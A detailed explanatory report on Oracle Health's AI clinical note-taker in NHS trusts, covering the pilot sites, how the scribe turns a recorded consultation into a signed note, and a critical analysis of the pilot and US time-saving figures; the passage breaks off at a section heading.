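# Oracle's AI clinical note-taker in NHS trusts

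## What Oracle announced and which hospitals use the tool

The Clinical AI Agent is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinician's note. Its maker is Oracle Health, the part of the American software company Oracle that supplies hospital record systems. On 12 February 2026, after pilots at several English hospitals, Oracle (2026) announced that the tool was available in the United Kingdom to the National Health Service (NHS) and private practices. Oracle sells this function there as Clinical Note.

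Most of the likely buyers in England are NHS trusts, public bodies that each run one or more hospitals or other services and buy much of their own software. After a national launch, each trust, or a group of trusts buying together, still has to choose a product, find the money, satisfy itself that the product is safe and teach staff to use it. Progress with Oracle's tool therefore differs from site to site.

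A hospital's electronic patient record, or EPR, is the main system in which it keeps patients' notes, results and orders (requests for things like blood tests, scans and drugs). Some hospitals moved to one only recently. According to BHR Hospitals' *Chief Executive's Board report November 2025* (2025), that trust in north-east London was using more than 25 million sheets of A4 a year when it introduced its EPR, and was the last acute trust (one that runs general hospitals) in the capital to rely on paper. Even with an EPR, somebody still has to type what the patient reported, what the doctor found and what they agreed to do next, and then produce a letter for the patient's GP, the family doctor.

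An AI scribe drafts a clinician's notes and letters. The NHS calls it ambient voice technology (AVT), "ambient" because the microphone picks up an ordinary conversation and nobody has to dictate. Software transcribes the recording, and a large language model, an AI model trained on text, turns the transcript into a structured note or a letter. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Oxford University Hospitals' *Successful AVT pilot at OUH shows promising results for staff and patients* (2026) describes AVT similarly, with the clinician checking each note for accuracy and completeness before it enters the health record.

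Oracle, a database company, moved into hospital records in 2022 when it bought Cerner for about $28 billion. Cerner, an American company, had sold record systems to hospitals for decades. The purchase gave Oracle a large British customer base and Millennium, the EPR that the pilot trusts use. Digital Health's *Oracle Health's clinical AI agent launches in UK after NHS pilot* (2026) cites a market report by Future Health Intelligence that put Oracle's share of EPRs among NHS acute trusts at 25% in March 2025. Oracle therefore already had the largest share of any supplier before it offered trusts the note-taker. Epic, another American company, had about 9.7%.

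### The launch

Oracle put the note-drafting part of the product on sale in February 2026. Oracle describes it as an assistant that works by voice and on screen and drafts structured notes for doctors to review and approve. The announcement doesn't include a price or the number of British users.

Oracle's usage figures come mostly from the United States, where it says the tool launched "just a year ago", which would be early 2025. By February 2026, more than 300 organisations were using it. Oracle also says the tool saves doctors a lot of time, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Such figures are hard to apply to the NHS anyway, because American clinics have to write notes for insurers as well as for other doctors.

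Oracle tied the launch to the British government's 10-Year Health Plan, which looks to new technology to improve care, and to its promise to invest $5 billion over five years in its UK cloud business. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, keeps a registry of AI scribe suppliers that have certified their own compliance with its criteria. Computer Weekly reported in *Oracle readies AI note-taker for NHS* that it could not find the product on the registry, and an Oracle spokesperson replied that the company was preparing its submission.

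### The pilot sites

Oracle names three trusts among those in the pilot: Barts Health, which runs The Royal London, St Bartholomew's and other hospitals in east London; Imperial College Healthcare, in west London; and Milton Keynes University Hospital, about 50 miles north-west of the capital. Barts Health's *AI scribes help doctors and patients* adds a fourth, Royal Berkshire, whose main hospital is in Reading. Neither Oracle nor Barts Health says what Royal Berkshire did with the tool or whether it plans to keep it.

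Milton Keynes was among the first customers to pilot the product. According to Oracle's *Milton Keynes University Hospital pioneers AI to combat clinician burnout*, an undated customer story, deployment took eight weeks, much of it spent getting the features to work in the UK for the first time. This seems to have spared the other hospitals some of the work. Clinicians used the tool in some outpatient departments and in the Same Day Emergency Care unit, which treats urgent cases that may not need a night in hospital. Before the pilot, outpatient notes and letters could take weeks to finalise. Robin Kearney, a consultant in acute medicine at the hospital, says in Oracle's announcement that he can now finish a letter and hand it to the patient before they leave the department.

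The Barts pilot is the only one with a published headcount. About 250 staff took part in the pilot, which Barts Health calls a national trial, and recorded their consultations with an app on their phones. The app's drafts go into Millennium, where the clinician can turn them into letters for the patient and the GP. Dominic Cavlan, a consultant and acute medicine lead at Barts, said on Perspectives on Health Tech (2026), a podcast hosted by Oracle, that orthopaedics, gastroenterology and dermatology had taken to it particularly well. He added that some of those departments were already experienced with Millennium. Trainers whom Barts calls its Red Shirts taught clinicians in the consulting room with the patient present, and Oracle staff sat in clinics collecting feedback. Cavlan thinks the hands-on training was a big part of why the pilot got moving quickly. That is plausible, and a reason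 for caution about the wider rollout, because a trust will struggle to give every clinician in several hospitals as much attention as it can give 250 people.

Deirdre Lyons, a consultant gynaecologist at Imperial, said on the same podcast that nominations for the pilot came from the trust's clinical divisions and from events where staff could see new digital products. The trust also emailed all its clinicians to gauge interest. She said finding interested people was key to getting the pilot started. This is a sensible way to begin, but it means the first users already liked the idea, so their enthusiasm is a weak guide to what reluctant colleagues would make of the tool. Most of the use was in outpatient clinics, and Lyons used it mainly in general gynaecology. Some specialist nurses also used it.

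According to Perspectives on Health Tech, Lyons said that Chelsea and Westminster, London North West and Hillingdon were also using the tool, and that "a wide variety of clinicians" were involved. These are the three other trusts in the North West London Acute Provider Collaborative, through which they and Imperial plan and buy together. Lyons gave no numbers for any of them, so a few volunteers or whole departments could be using it at each trust.

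None of these accounts includes a pilot's start date. Oracle published nearly all of the first-hand testimony, in its press release, customer story or podcast. The clinicians are real users with no obvious reason to invent what they report, but Oracle chose whom to quote, and a clinician who had tried the tool and stopped using it would be unlikely to appear.

### A finished pilot or a continuing trial

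Oracle presents the pilot as over in its press release, describing a "successful pilot program" and reporting that the three named trusts "are now deploying the solution more broadly". Later in the same press release, however, Sanjay Gautama, Imperial's chief clinical information officer (the senior clinician responsible for a trust's software), refers to "our ongoing trial". Gautama holds the same post for the wider north-west London health system, so this is unlikely to be a mistake by someone far from the decision.

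Most likely, the trusts had reached different stages and Oracle described them all as if they had reached the most advanced one. Barts Health had plainly decided to adopt the tool, writing that it was "investing in CAA [Clinical AI Agent] at scale" and would build it into Millennium's own functions. It would extend the tool across outpatient clinics and emergency departments "over the coming months", and to inpatients later. A reader's comment under the article is dated 10 February 2026, so the trust had published its plans at least two days before Oracle's launch.

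It makes sense to start with outpatient appointments before inpatient work. An outpatient appointment is mostly a conversation between two people in a quiet room, with one note and one letter at the end. A ward round has several staff talking over a patient who may say little, and Cavlan expects inpatient work to involve "even more collaborative consultations". Sarah Jensen, Barts's group chief informatics officer, nevertheless hopes the technology will change ward rounds, the reporting of scans and tests, and the meetings where specialists discuss a case together. Barts has described these uses as an ambition, and its published pilot results concern consultations.

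According to Oracle's customer story, Milton Keynes was still piloting the tool across a range of user groups, "with an aim to extend usage to more users". Kearney mentions plans there to add orders and a desktop version, and expects similar tools for nurses. The story is undated, so the hospital may have progressed further by the time of the launch.

The difference between "deploying" and "trial" matters more at Imperial because the trust was also looking at other suppliers. On 18 August 2025 the North West London Acute Provider Collaborative published *Ambient Voice Technology* (2025), a notice on the government's procurement website inviting companies to describe what they could offer the four trusts. Suppliers had two weeks to reply. The notice was market research and did not commit anyone to buy, but it shows that the collaborative did not regard Oracle's tool as the automatic choice.

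### Since February

The collaborative was still choosing an AI scribe some weeks after the launch. HTN's *North West London Acute Provider Collaborative on EPR, ambient voice, FDP*, a trade-press report that appears to date from about April 2026, describes the purchase as "moving toward the evaluation stage", with a full business case to come only after the procurement. So Imperial and its neighbours had yet to pick a long-term supplier when Oracle announced that Imperial was deploying its tool more broadly. The use that Lyons describes across the four trusts is best read as an extended trial. It is not clear whether Oracle has since won the contract.

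One of the collaborative's requirements may have counted against Clinical Note as Oracle launched it. The August 2025 notice required a product that could also do medical coding, which means translating a note into the standard codes hospitals use for records and payment. Oracle did not mention coding in its announcement of the UK product. On 19 August 2026 Oracle added automated coding to the Clinical AI Agent, along with dictation and help with reviewing a patient's chart, but only in the United States. The coding it described was for professional fees, a feature of American billing, so an NHS trust would need a different kind.

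Oracle also released its version for nurses in the US first. Hughes (2026), in *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*, reported on 14 September that US nurses could now use the agent to search patients' charts by voice and generate nursing summaries, which is close to what Kearney had expected for Milton Keynes. As the US product gains functions, readers can rely less on its name to tell what a British hospital has. A result from a US hospital in late 2026 may concern functions that Clinical Note lacks.

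Not all the other trusts in England that run Millennium have followed Barts. According to Digital Health's *London NHS trusts to roll out AI scribing to 20,000 clinicians*, four trusts in south-west London that share the system chose an AI scribe from a different company, Lyrebird Health, for 20,000 clinicians over four years. In the north-west, East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust (ELHT) planned to try "our EPR suppliers AVT agent", meaning Oracle's, in January 2026. ELHT had been developing another AI scribe, CLEARnote, with the company 33N and using it in pre-operative assessment since September 2024, and it intended to extend AI scribes across the trust where appropriate and safe. ELHT gave this account before the Oracle trial was due to start, and it is unclear whether the trial went ahead.

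Barts is therefore the one trust with both a public commitment to Oracle's tool and a stated order for introducing it. Its progress by December 2026 is harder to establish. The figure of about 250 is for the pilot, and neither Oracle nor Barts Health gave a target or running total for the rollout when they announced it. Barts Health's *Board meetings and papers* links to papers from five board meetings held between March and November 2026, which would be the natural place for a progress report. No figure has been found for how many clinicians now use Clinical Note, at Barts or across the NHS.

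## How a recorded consultation becomes a signed note

A clinician using Clinical Note does little more than start a recording on a phone, stop it, and correct the draft that appears in Millennium a few minutes later. Oracle and its customers have described these steps well, but have said much less about what the software does between the recording and the draft. The fullest instructions are in Northern Light Health's *Clinical AI Agent (CAA) Preferences and Tips* (2025), a staff guide from a hospital group in Maine. It covers office visits, the nearest American equivalent of NHS outpatient appointments. No NHS trust appears to have published its own guide, but Barts Health outlines the same sequence in a few sentences. The British version may have different settings and templates.

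NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers all AI scribes, is the most useful source on the steps that happen out of sight. It lists questions for hospitals to ask suppliers, and Oracle has not publicly answered several of them.

In this invented example, a 62-year-old retired postman comes to an orthopaedic clinic about his right knee. The draft note from the appointment is also invented.

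### Recording the appointment

The surgeon begins by telling the patient about the tool, as NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires. The patient can refuse, but the surgeon doesn't need his explicit consent. Northern Light Health, by contrast, has its staff obtain verbal consent. A compulsory setting in the app then adds a sentence to the note stating that the patient consented, presumably even if the clinician forgot to ask.

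The surgeon logs in to the app with the details she uses for the hospital record and taps the patient's name on the day's schedule, which ties the recording to that patient and appointment. In the American version, this works only after staff have marked the patient as arrived, so a delay at reception can hold up the recording. Tapping the wrong name or letting one recording run into the next appointment is a worse problem. Northern Light tells clinicians who see more than one patient at a time to stop or pause the first recording before starting the second.

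The phone then lies between the surgeon and the patient and records whatever is audible. It doesn't record what the surgeon sees or feels unless she describes it aloud, so a silent examination leads to an omission, a relevant fact missing from the note. Northern Light also lets clinicians speak to the app alone, to give the reason for the visit beforehand or add a point after the patient has gone, as long as they have not yet sent the recording.

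If the surgeon answers a call on the phone she is recording with, the recording pauses, and it may not start if another app is using the microphone. She can resume a paused recording for up to six hours, after which the app sends off whatever it has recorded. A doctor who forgets to resume after a call could therefore receive a neat draft that covers only part of the consultation. Long appointments are less of a problem. Northern Light's 2025 guide recommends the tool for appointments of up to 90 minutes, and Northern Light Health's *Clinical AI Agent (CAA) Preferences and Tips for Inpatient Providers* (2026) raises that to 120.

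At a knee clinic, a patient apologises for being late and says roadworks held up his bus. His knee has hurt on stairs for about six months. "I can't kneel at the allotment any more," he says, "and the tomatoes were doing so well." The surgeon asks about painkillers. He says he takes ibuprofen most days, then corrects himself: "No, sorry, my GP stopped that in March because of my stomach. It's paracetamol now." The surgeon bends the knee, says aloud that it reaches 110 degrees and isn't swollen, and tells him she suspects osteoarthritis. They agree on an X-ray, physiotherapy and another appointment in three months.

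### From sound to text

When the surgeon taps "Send for note generation", the app sends the recording away for transcription. Oracle's brochure *Restore the joy of practicing medicine* (2025) says that the tool turns a transcript into a note, but doesn't explain how the tool produces the transcript or how accurate it is.

AI scribes in general can get words wrong, and NHS England warns that they may do less well with some accents and dialects, people who speak English as a second language and people who have speech disorders. If the software transcribed "my GP stopped that in March" as "my GP started that in March", the patient would appear to be taking a drug that upsets his stomach. Such an error can be harder to spot than a misspelling in a typed note, because a language model can build a fluent sentence around the wrong word.

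The software may also need to work out who is speaking. "It's paracetamol now" is a report if the patient says it but could be an instruction if the surgeon does. If the patient's wife had come along and mentioned her own heart attack, a system that confused the two voices might add it to his history. NHS England suggests that hospitals ask whether a product labels each speaker in the transcript. Oracle (2026) claims "high accuracy" in recognising the voices of patients, accompanying carers and clinicians, but it gives no figure, and the announcement is about American emergency and inpatient notes. How Clinical Note separates speakers in a British clinic is not public.

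Oracle said in an American announcement that the tool was designed to draft notes in multiple languages, but its description of the feature didn't list them. Oracle didn't mention languages at the British launch. A trust in east London would want to know which ones the tool supports. If an AI scribe has translated a consultation, NHS England suggests that someone who understands the language may need to check the result.

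Oracle does not name the speech-recognition system or the large language model in its brochure or press releases. The only remark on hosting comes from Sarah Jensen of Barts, who says in Oracle's British announcement that the recording "is processed in the trust system". That could mean the trust's own computers or a part of Oracle's cloud that the trust rents. The processing probably doesn't happen on the phone, since the app sends each recording off and, in the American version, keeps no copy on the device.

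### What the language model keeps

The language model receives the transcript and some information from the patient's record, then drafts a note under headings. An extractive summary copies passages from the transcript, while an abstractive one combines information into new sentences. Oracle doesn't use these terms, but its brochure quotes an American nurse practitioner who liked how the tool pulled together what a patient had said as they moved between subjects, which is abstractive summarising. This produces a more readable note, but it also makes fabrication possible because the model writes sentences that nobody spoke.

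The note's headings come from a template. Oracle says clinicians can use their preferred templates and that the tool supports more than 30 specialties. At Northern Light Health, an office note has sections for the history of the present illness, a review of symptoms elsewhere in the body, the examination, and the assessment and plan. Clinicians who dislike how the tool writes up the examination can switch that section off and use their own standard text.

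Clinicians can also influence the draft by how they talk. Northern Light advises them to use structured sentences, pause between topics, repeat anything important, and announce a change of subject with a phrase like "Let us talk about your complaint today". So although clinicians stop typing, they may have to say more aloud during the consultation.

For the patient with the bad knee, a good draft might look like this:

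> History: Right knee pain on stairs for about six months. Can no longer kneel at his allotment. Takes paracetamol. GP stopped ibuprofen in March because of stomach trouble.<br>
> Examination: Right knee bends to 110 degrees. No swelling.<br>
> Assessment and plan: Suspected osteoarthritis. X-ray of right knee, physiotherapy, review in three months.

The note leaves out the bus and the tomatoes. It keeps the allotment because being unable to kneel there shows how much the patient's knee limits him. He mentioned the allotment and the tomatoes together, so a filter that simply deleted sentences about gardening would have removed both.

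The painkillers are harder to record. A draft that listed both ibuprofen and paracetamol as current medicines would be wrong, even though the patient said he took both, because he then said he had stopped ibuprofen. A draft that listed only paracetamol would be accurate but would omit why he stopped ibuprofen, and the next doctor might prescribe it again.

Oracle's customers describe the filtering in broad terms. Jensen says the tool removes conversation irrelevant to diagnosis or treatment, and Northern Light gives "How are the kids?" as an example of what it leaves out. Other AI scribes do something similar. Cambridge University Hospitals, which is not among the named Oracle pilot sites, tells patients that private conversation unrelated to their care is not included in the record by default. Oracle has not published a rule for deciding what is relevant, and a language model may not follow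 one that anyone could write down. Small talk about family can sometimes matter to treatment, for example if the patient looks after a disabled son and couldn't manage six weeks on crutches.

Drafts can also contain too much. Northern Light warns staff that the tool tends to split one diagnosis into several entries. A patient with constipation may end up with separate entries for reduced appetite, bowel changes and family history. The hospital group presents this as thoroughness, but the extra entries take time to read and may make it harder for a GP to see what to do next.

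Northern Light's guide tells clinicians to avoid the words "suspicious, suspected or ruled out" while recording. It gives no reason, but a likely one is American billing, since outpatient clinics there are not supposed to code a suspected diagnosis as confirmed. The advice would be odd in an NHS clinic. The surgeon in the example only suspects osteoarthritis, and she would want the note to record her doubt until the X-ray comes back. It isn't known whether British trusts give their staff the same advice.

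### Checking, signing and sending

The draft normally reaches the record within a few minutes, but at Northern Light unreliable Wi-Fi can extend the wait to an hour. This is a particular problem for clinics that hope to give patients their letters before they leave.

The surgeon then reads the draft in Millennium, edits it and signs it. Northern Light tells clinicians to look for errors of omission, inclusion and fabrication, and holds them ultimately accountable for the note. Deirdre Lyons of Imperial said on Perspectives on Health Tech that clinicians have to review the tool's output every time, even if it is right 90% of the time, a figure she gave as an illustration rather than a measured accuracy rate. NHS England requires a check after every use, with corrections made before anything enters the record. It also asks clinicians to remove information about other people that doesn't belong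 there, such as a sister's depression mentioned in passing.

Omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because they aren't on the page, so the surgeon has to remember what the patient said. By the end of a busy clinic, she may have heard a dozen other patients describe their painkillers. In the American version she can play back the recording for a limited time, though Northern Light expects clinicians to need this only rarely. Northern Light's guides don't mention a transcript she could search for "ibuprofen". NHS England suggests asking suppliers whether users can see and correct the transcript, which seems one of the more useful questions on its list.

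Finally, Barts clinicians make a letter from the note in Millennium. Lyons says that she uses all or part of her note for the GP's letter. Neither Barts nor Lyons explains how much of this the software does. Software that rewrites the note could introduce new errors, while a clinician who pastes in the whole note may bury the request to the GP in a page of detail. Any mistake left at this point gets copied into the GP's files as well as the hospital's. The patient now has a copy too, though, and could notice a mistake such as the wrong painkiller.

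NHS England recommends that letters written with the help of an AI scribe end with a line disclosing this and stating that the professional responsible for the content has reviewed it. Northern Light has clinicians set the app to put a similar statement near the top of the note.

### What the link to the record adds

Many AI scribes began as separate apps, whose users copied the finished note into the patient's record. A clinician doing this can paste the note into the wrong patient's record. NHS England calls integration with the EPR "an essential requirement", partly because it removes the copying step and helps notes reach the correct record. Lyons considers integration the most important feature of Oracle's tool for the same reason.

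The protection depends on picking the right patient at the start. The 2026 version of the app that Northern Light Health uses can also record patients who aren't on the clinician's list, or record while the phone is offline. The clinician types a temporary label, then adds the patient's record and visit numbers before the app can produce a note. This option is useful when the network fails, but it brings back some of the risk of human error that the link was supposed to remove.

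The other advantage is that the tool can use the patient's existing hospital record. Oracle says that it merges conditions already on the chart with the draft. According to Northern Light's more exact guides, the history in an outpatient note comes from the conversation, while the assessment and plan also draw on the problem list, the record's running list of the patient's diagnoses and complaints. Before sending the recording, clinicians select the problems they dealt with. Part of the purpose is specific to the US, where certain diagnoses affect what insurers pay, but the list also gives the model headings for the plan.

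If the problem list is out of date, however, the model starts from outdated information. Oracle also does not describe any check by the outpatient tool that compares what the patient says with the medicines on record. If Millennium still lists ibuprofen for the man with the bad knee, the tool may not flag this, and the surgeon would have to correct the list herself.

Notes for hospital stays draw more on the record and carry more of this risk. For an inpatient's daily progress note, the American version uses the previous day's note as well as the new conversation, and is supposed to carry forward what is still relevant and update the rest. Doctors have long done this by copying the previous day's note, which is known to carry errors forward for days. An AI model might catch some of those errors, but it might also rephrase them so that they no longer look copied.

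### What Oracle added in the United States in 2026

Oracle released four groups of functions for American customers during the year:

- On 2 February, Oracle (2026) added order drafting. The tool picks out the clinician's instructions from the conversation and prepares orders for laboratory tests, scans, prescriptions and follow-up appointments, which the clinician reviews and approves. To fill in the details it uses the patient's earlier orders and the preferences of the doctor and the organisation.
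- On 11 March, Oracle extended note drafting to emergency departments and inpatient wards. Emergency notes can draw on triage notes and earlier examinations, and can include test results that come up in conversation. According to Northern Light Health's *Clinical AI Agent (CAA) Preferences and Tips for Emergency & WIC Providers* (2026), the first recording fills in the whole note and later ones update only the assessment and plan. Clinicians have to say the time aloud at each re-examination.
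- On 19 August, Oracle (2026) added coding, dictation and chart review. The coding function suggests billing codes for the clinician's fee, dictation types speech directly into any text field, and chart review summarises a patient's history, medicines and results. In its technical documentation for chart review, Oracle gives the example of asking whether a patient has ever had a rash from penicillin. The answer comes with links to the entries it is based on.
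- On 14 September, Oracle released the voice search and summaries for nurses that Hughes reported. AtlantiCare, a health system in New Jersey, was preparing to give its nurses shift summaries and a way to enter individual measurements by voice, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AtlantiCare cuts documentation time by 50% with Oracle AI*.

None of these announcements covers the UK, and there is no sign that Oracle has released any of these functions there since. At the British launch, Oracle named only one function, Clinical Note. The surgeon in the knee clinic would therefore get a note that mentions an X-ray but would still have to order the X-ray herself. Some of the American functions may also need to be regulated differently from a tool that only drafts notes.

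Oracle's product descriptions can mislead readers about which functions are available. Its December 2025 brochure listed order creation among the tool's capabilities two months before the American announcement of that feature, and dictation eight months before. Oracle (2025) had already included dictation in a description of the app in June 2025. On its current product page, Oracle mixes existing functions with planned ones, such as tracking whether a patient is ready to go home, and adds in a footnote that not all features are on sale "in the United States or elsewhere".

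Emergency care is the most likely source of confusion. Milton Keynes has used the tool in its Same Day Emergency Care unit, and Barts announced plans for its emergency departments in February, a month before Oracle released the specialised emergency version in America. British doctors can record a conversation in an emergency department and get an ordinary note. Neither trust has said whether they also get a draft that draws on triage notes and updates after each re-examination.

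## What the NHS pilots measured

Of the four trusts that piloted Clinical Note, only Barts has published any numbers. Oracle mentions "positive feedback throughout" at Milton Keynes but gives no figures. Deirdre Lyons and Sanjay Gautama of Imperial have praised the tool without giving measured results, and there are no known results from Royal Berkshire.

Barts Health has published very little itself. It reported that over two-thirds of clinicians in its pilot of about 250 staff believed the quality of their consultations had improved, and that over half saved at least five minutes per appointment. Dominic Cavlan said on Perspectives on Health Tech that the time clinicians spent in the record fell by 10–15% per encounter, and that a third of the doctors who answered a survey thought they could see an extra patient in each clinic. Oracle's larger claims about savings come from the United States.

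### Five minutes per appointment

The five minutes is the clinicians' own estimate. Barts Health states it as fact, but Cavlan attributes it to a survey, and HTN's *Barts Health plans to invest in AVT at scale* says clinicians reported it. Cavlan also leaves out the "over half" and says that clinicians were saving at least five minutes per patient, which makes the result sound more uniform than it was. Nearly half of the respondents may have saved less than five minutes, or no time.

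Barts hasn't published the survey questions or the response rate. "Over half" could mean more than 125 people if all 250 or so replied, or as few as 31 if only 60 did, and in that case the people who replied would probably be the keener ones. The Oracle staff in the clinics also ran the surveys, and clinicians may find it awkward to tell the people helping them use the app that it made no difference.

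The 10–15% fall comes from software that measures how long clinicians spend in the record, so it doesn't depend on their memory or politeness. Cavlan didn't say how long they spent there before the pilot, so the percentage can't be converted into minutes. If a clinician used to spend 12 minutes per patient in Millennium, a fall of 10–15% would save 1.2 to 1.8 minutes. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, a similar percentage fall in time spent on notes with another company's tool came to less than a minute per appointment.

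A 10–15% fall would save five minutes per patient only if the clinician had been spending 33 to 50 minutes in each patient's record. Cavlan's clinic might come close, since he allows new patients 45 minutes and used to have another half hour of documentation afterwards. His example of where five minutes is significant is an orthopaedic clinic with ten-minute appointments, but clinicians there almost certainly spend far less time in the record.

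Both results could be right. The survey figure is the share of people above a threshold, while the log figure appears to be an average. If 55% of clinicians saved exactly five minutes and the rest saved nothing, the average saving would be 2.75 minutes. That is a fall of 10–15% if clinicians started from about 18 to 28 minutes per patient, which is long but possible. Oracle's American customers differ too much to suggest a baseline for Barts. At Torrance Memorial, a medical practice in California, Oracle reports a saving of 6 minutes 55 seconds per encounter, or 23%, which implies that doctors had been spending about 30 minutes on documentation for each patient. At AtlantiCare, a New Jersey health system, emergency doctors had been spending under six minutes.

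The logs also don't count work done outside the record. Cavlan says that letters at Barts used to involve dictation software and third-party apps, with several steps and people. The Millennium logs wouldn't show time saved on that work, so some clinicians may have saved more time than the logs show. On the other hand, the logs probably don't count the time it takes to set up the recording on the phone. They also include tasks like looking up test results, which Clinical Note doesn't speed up, so a large cut in writing time can look small as a share of all time in the record.

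Barts hasn't reported a control group for either figure. Some of the improvement may have come from the training, since the Red Shirt trainers could also have shown clinicians quicker ways to use Millennium. Comparing these clinicians with colleagues still waiting for the tool would have helped to separate the tool's effect from the training's.

### An extra patient in every session

Barts Health writes that the tool improves productivity "by enabling clinicians to see an extra patient in every session". According to Cavlan, the survey asked doctors whether the system would allow them to see an extra patient per clinic, and a third said yes. The trust's claim therefore seems to be based on a minority's opinion about what they could do. A count of patients seen per clinic before and after the pilot would be much better evidence. Barts should be able to get this from its appointment system,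 but it hasn't published it.

Lyons warned on Perspectives on Health Tech that the benefit was difficult to quantify, then gave an example. A clinician who saves five minutes per patient and sees up to ten patients in a clinic gains 50 minutes, which is enough to see another patient. This assumes a full clinic and a five-minute saving on every patient. With the average saving of 2.75 minutes from the example above, the gain is about 27 minutes. With the 12-minute baseline and the fall recorded in the logs, it is between 12 and 18 minutes, which might be enough for a short follow-up appointment but not for one of Cavlan's new patients.

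To make room for another patient, the time saved also has to fall within the clinic session. If a consultant used to stay 50 minutes late to finish notes, saving 50 minutes lets them go home on time, and adding a patient would make the clinic overrun again. Cavlan and Lyons both describe clinics that now finish on time, and Lyons would also like to use the time for training, teaching, research and talking to patients. These are good uses, but each leaves less time for an extra appointment.

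Even when the savings fall within the session, they come to only a few minutes at a time. To combine those minutes into a usable slot, the clinic has to shorten its appointments or call patients in early, if they have already arrived. Someone has to book the extra patient, and if the session runs on, the room and any nurse needed must be free for longer. The extra patient may then need a scan or a follow-up appointment, and there may already be a queue for those.

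Health Innovation Network's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2026), published on 2 December, makes a similar point about AI scribes in general. It says saved time may become extra capacity, but may also go into fuller consultations, better records or staff wellbeing. It advises agreeing before the launch which of these matters most, so that there is something to measure against. Barts doesn't appear to have published such a target for its pilot. According to HIT Consultant's *The AI Scribe Reality Check* (2026), clinicians who adopted an AI scribe at five American health systems using other companies' products saw about half an extra patient a week, far less than one per session.

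Cavlan makes a different and possibly better argument for higher productivity. He says clinicians are now reluctant to add outpatient clinics because each one creates "a mountain of administrative work". If the tool removes enough of that work, they might agree to run more clinics, without having to fit more patients into each one. Lyons adds that better consultations and notes can sometimes make a follow-up visit unnecessary, which would free an appointment even if the tool saved no time. Neither gives figures, but a trust could check both ideas by counting clinics and follow-ups.

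### Oracle's American savings

At the British launch, Oracle said that the tool, by then in more than 300 organisations, had helped save doctors more than 200,000 hours and had cut average documentation time per patient by approximately 40%. The hours saved average only about 670 per organisation over roughly a year, or 13 a week. Fewer than three full-time clinicians would save that much in a year at the rate Oracle reports for AtlantiCare, which is 66 minutes per clinician per day.

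Oracle (2026) reports that clinicians at Southwest General, a hospital in Ohio, generated about 81,800 notes with the tool in a year. At five minutes saved per note, that would be about 6,800 hours, so 30 similar organisations would account for all 200,000 hours. Many of the 300 organisations probably had only just started using the tool, were small, or used it in only a few clinics. The average saving per note could also be well under five minutes.

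In a subheading of its 2 February 2026 announcement, Oracle attributed the 200,000 hours to what "customers report", but it did not explain how those customers had counted them. By August, Oracle had raised the total to more than 400,000. Mboizi (2026) pointed out in *Oracle Expands Health Clinical AI Agent With Coding and Chart Review* that the company did not disclose how it calculated that figure or whether anyone had independently verified it.

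The British announcement doesn't give a method for its 40% figure either. In March 2025, Oracle (2025) had reported an average saving of nearly 30% a day among its users, also without giving a method. The most likely source of the 40% is AtlantiCare, one of the first customers. Oracle's *World's most advanced AI agent delivers life-changing value for doctors and patients* (2024) reports that clinicians there spend 41% less time on documentation. According to a footnote, Oracle itself compared use of the tool with use of PowerChart, the ordinary way of writing notes in Millennium, over two months. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AtlantiCare sees 80% adoption of Oracle’s AI agent*, AtlantiCare's chief information officer gave a figure of 42%, based on more than 6,000 visits. The pilot there began with about 50 clinicians.

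A month after the British launch, Oracle was again giving the 41% as AtlantiCare's result. Oracle may have newer data from all its customers, with nearly the same figure. If it doesn't, it has presented one early customer's result as the average for 300 organisations.

Oracle's results for other customers have more informative footnotes. Most of the data comes from Lights On Network, Oracle's service for tracking how clinicians use its record system. Oracle compares a period before the tool arrived with a later one, and never reports a control group. In Oracle's *St. John's Health helps reduce documentation burden for physicians*, which has the largest savings, the two periods are two years apart. At Covenant Health in Tennessee, Oracle compared the first half of 2024 with the second half of 2025. Many other things can change in a hospital over that time.

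Oracle also often leaves out clinicians who hardly used the tool. The results in Oracle's *Northern Arizona Healthcare streamlines physician workflows with AI* cover only those who used it for more than half of their notes. At St. John's, this rule left 39 of 53 physicians in the results. The rule is reasonable for measuring what the tool does for people who like it, but it excludes a doctor who found the tool slow and went back to typing. A trust that pays for every clinician needs the average for all of them.

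Oracle applied the same rule at Beacon Health in Indiana, where clinicians' active time in the record fell by 7% per patient. Oracle says this saved 35 minutes a day. If 35 minutes were 7% of the total, clinicians would have been active in the record for 500 minutes a day, or more than eight hours, not counting time away from the screen. One of the two figures is probably wrong, or they measure different things.

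The choice of measure also makes a large difference. At Sarah Bush Lincoln in Illinois, Oracle found that the same 50 clinicians spent 25% less time on documentation but only 14.8% less time in the record overall. For Southwest General, Oracle describes the 18.6% figure as time in the record in the main text but as documentation time in the footnote. The table uses the footnote's definition and includes Barts for comparison.

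| Organisation | Fall in documentation time | Fall in all time in the record | Clinicians counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| St. John's Health | 74% | 41% | Frequent users |
| AtlantiCare (outpatients) | 41% | Not given | Not stated |
| Sarah Bush Lincoln | 25% | 14.8% | 50 pilot users |
| Torrance Memorial | 23% | Not given | Frequent users |
| Southwest General | 18.6% | Not given | Not stated |
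| Northern Arizona Healthcare | 15.6% | 10.6% | Frequent users |
| Covenant Health | Not given | 14.7% | Frequent users |
| Beacon Health | Not given | 7% | Frequent users |
| Barts Health | Not given | 10–15% | Not stated |

Only two of the six figures for documentation time reach 40%, and the middle of the range is about 24%. The figures also come from customers Oracle chose to write about. Barts's 10–15% looks believable beside the American figures for all time in the record, most of which are between 7% and 15%. A British trust would do better to plan around that range than 40%.

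Oracle reports that doctors' documentation time in AtlantiCare's emergency departments fell by 37%, from 5 minutes 36 seconds per patient to 3 minutes 18 seconds, although those times give a fall of 41%. Nobody can say how much of the saving came from the AI, because Oracle and the hospital also reorganised how the doctors worked and documented when they introduced the tool.

The most independent evidence on Oracle's product comes from KLAS, an American firm that surveys users of health software. KLAS interviewed one person at each of 17 organisations, whom it found without Oracle's help. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health’s Clinical AI Agent excels in EHR integration*, 94% said they would buy the tool again, which must mean 16 of the 17. They rated its integration with the electronic health record highly but gave its functionality a C, and some reported inaccuracies and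 occasional downtime. Because KLAS asked for opinions, its survey is good evidence of customer satisfaction but weak evidence of how much time the tool saves.

### What clinicians like about it

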